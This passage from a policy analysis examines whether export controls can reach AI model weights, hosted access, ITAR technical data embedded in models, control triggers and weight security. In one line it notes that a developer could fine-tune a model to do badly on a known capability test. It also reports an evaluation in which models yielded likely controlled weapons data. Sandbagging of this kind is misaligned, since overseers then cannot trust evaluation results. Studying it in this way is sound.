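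The harder legal problem is that the weights never left Anthropic's servers, and people who prompt Fable see only its answers. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

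The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese companies doing this. If enough answers let a rival copy the model's abilities, access begins to resemble a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to software. The regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By that comparison, the possibility of laborious extraction apparently isn't enough to make access to a model a deemed export.

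Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the order's legal framework, which he calls plausible on its face. He considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers the company might need to fix the fault. He also points out that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already covered it.

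The department had good authority over the weights file, which wasn't being moved, but its authority over the use it wanted to stop was doubtful. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges its authority over that use. An agency needs a clearer law to control a hosted model, but probably not to stop a company from sending weights abroad.

### Approval without a published standard

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any power to require licences for new models. The same section sets up a classified government benchmark for detecting dangerous cyber capabilities, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes it as the groundwork for a mandatory system. Developers may voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review, as Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing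 Framework for Frontier AI*.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 soon showed that this was not entirely voluntary in practice. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released the model only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval to launch more widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that such steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the June order may have been legitimate. It objects that the president acted without a statute and in near-total secrecy, against a company the administration was already fighting in court.

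The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but did not publish it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The November repeal deleted entry 4E091, which covered model weights in the control list (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, one of several attempts to create a process by statute, was still a bill in early December 2026. Developers therefore have no published threshold to consult, but Commerce could send another letter at any time.

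Critics also doubt that controlling one company's model achieves much. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points to new Chinese models with downloadable weights, but concedes that these had not been shown to equal Mythos and that a control can gain time. That seems fair. A delay of a few months can help people repair software before attackers get the same tools, but it needs to be long enough for them to finish.

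### Export-controlled data inside the weights

Neither the 2025 rule nor the June letter depended on training data. But older export law protects particular information, and it could apply to weights the way classification does. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict "technical data", meaning information needed to design, develop, produce or operate defence articles such as missiles. Much of this information is unclassified.

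If a defence contractor fine-tunes an open-weight model on 2,000 unclassified specifications for a military radar, no regulation or ruling seems to settle whether the resulting file is technical data. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the definition depends on what information does, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it. On that basis, the file contains technical data if someone could recover the antenna's tolerances from it, but not if it encodes only how engineers lay out a specification. This is the same as the access rule, and it matches the most defensible reading of Executive Order 13526.

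The contractor has a strong reason to assume that the weights contain controlled data until it has tested the model. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be liable even if it acted honestly. If the contractor e-mails the weights to a partner in another country and someone later extracts the tolerances, an earlier test that found nothing may reduce the penalty, but the contractor may still be liable.

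Export and classification rules differ on people who could see restricted information but don't. Under Executive Order 13526, the opportunity to learn classified information counts as access. Commerce's rules for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, do not count potential access as a release. If the contractor's model had learned about a controlled machine tool instead of a radar, there would have been no release to a foreign engineer with permission to query it until an answer revealed controlled technology. The contractor could use logs to show what each person had learned, but a security officer could not rely on them because they record a disclosure only after it happens.

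A model can also produce controlled information that it did not learn from controlled documents. The Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist who used to assess items under ITAR, asked models from four leading American developers only straightforward questions about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check the answers, so the test doesn't show how much of the information would work.

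Just Security argues that when a user abroad obtains an answer containing export-controlled information from a company's server, the exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access. The user is the recipient, and only the company can decide what safeguards to apply. This is probably the best reading of the regulations, but companies would struggle to comply. Deciding whether one piece of information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on who receives it. A Canadian in Canada may need no licence for an item that the law forbids a Russian in Russia to receive.

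Companies can't avoid export controls just by showing that they trained a model on public web pages. Export law exempts published information, but a model may combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published, and an answer written for one user does not count as publication.

Open weights upset this allocation of responsibility. If a person in another country downloads a model and runs it at home, the model's answers never cross a border, and the developer can't see the questions or control the answers. The only possible export was the release of the weights. But Commerce's rules exempt technology that anyone may obtain without restriction, so publishing the weights seems to end control over them just when it matters most. An agency that wants to stop such a release has to act before the weights are published.

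### Compute, capability and provenance

Officials can decide which weights to control by measuring the computation used in training, testing what the model can do, or tracing its training data. The table compares these methods. The June letter did not use any of them systematically.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large models, whatever they learned | Small models holding secrets, and capable models trained efficiently | Low, if the developer keeps hardware records |
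| Capability tests | Dangerous skills from any source | Memorised facts, and skills the testers fail to draw out | High, because it takes experts, secure facilities and many attempts |
| Data provenance | Models of any size that learned from restricted data | Dangerous skills learned from public data | Low for a developer with good records, very high for an outsider |

Compute is an attractive basis for a control threshold because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and officials can check the calculation without seeing the model. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. A fixed threshold also comes to cover harmless models as hardware gets cheaper.

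Capability tests measure the thing that worries officials, but the results are noisy. In a simulated cyber-attack with several steps, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in three. Ten attempts cannot separate those two models. Suppose officials set the threshold at a 25% success rate and wanted to measure a model's rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. They would need about

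1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.05² = 288 attempts.

Even then they would know about only one kind of attack, carried out with the tools the testers happened to supply. A developer could also fine-tune a model to do badly on a known test, which is one argument for keeping the benchmark classified. But secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether officials apply the same standard to every company, and judging by the House members' questions, this was already in doubt.

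Data provenance is most useful where the other criteria fail. A test of hacking skill would not flag the office's model, and its training used far too little computing to reach any sensible threshold, yet it might reveal an informant's name. A one-line record that it had trained on Secret reports would be enough to stop someone from publishing it by mistake. Provenance would have been useless in June, since nobody suggested that Fable's abilities came from restricted documents. Grading biological data has the same limit, because a model may learn a dangerous skill from unrestricted sequences.

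An agency can use training compute to decide which large models to test, and keep provenance records for every model, including small ones. Staff can make these records with little effort during training, but may be unable to reconstruct them afterwards.

### How well to guard the file

Deciding to control weights does not determine how much protection they need. The 2025 rule allowed only companies based in the closest allied countries to store controlled weights in countries outside the most restricted group, and their data centres there had to meet strict standards for cybersecurity, buildings, staff and supply chains.

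RAND, a research organisation, had proposed a more graduated scheme in 2024, with five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The first level should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth should stop the leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations, and the fifth should stop them when stealing the weights is a top priority.

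An attacker's interest in a model may have little to do with its size. A criminal gang would probably rather steal Mythos than the office's fine-tuned model, but a foreign intelligence service looking for an informant might assign its best people to steal the smaller model. The office should therefore protect its model against the most capable thief its reports might attract, even though the public model it fine-tuned needs no protection from theft.

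Laboratories also have to protect weights and unreleased models from their own staff. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use for export-controlled work. Under such a plan, a laboratory would log how employees use internal models, screen people with access, and secure its buildings and networks. Internal models need particular care because they may be more capable than public ones and lack their safeguards.

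None of this helps once a developer has published the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises that the developer can no longer recall them. The office's 14-gigabyte file takes less than two minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because the weights were on servers it controlled. If it had published them, the same letter would have stopped further downloads from the company, but every existing copy would have kept working.

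Governments can still restrict some of what people need to run a published model. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls work after publication only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, and BIS's November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the rule could hinder a company that wanted to train a large model or serve one to millions of people. It would not stop someone from running the office's model, which needs only one chip to answer a question about an informant.
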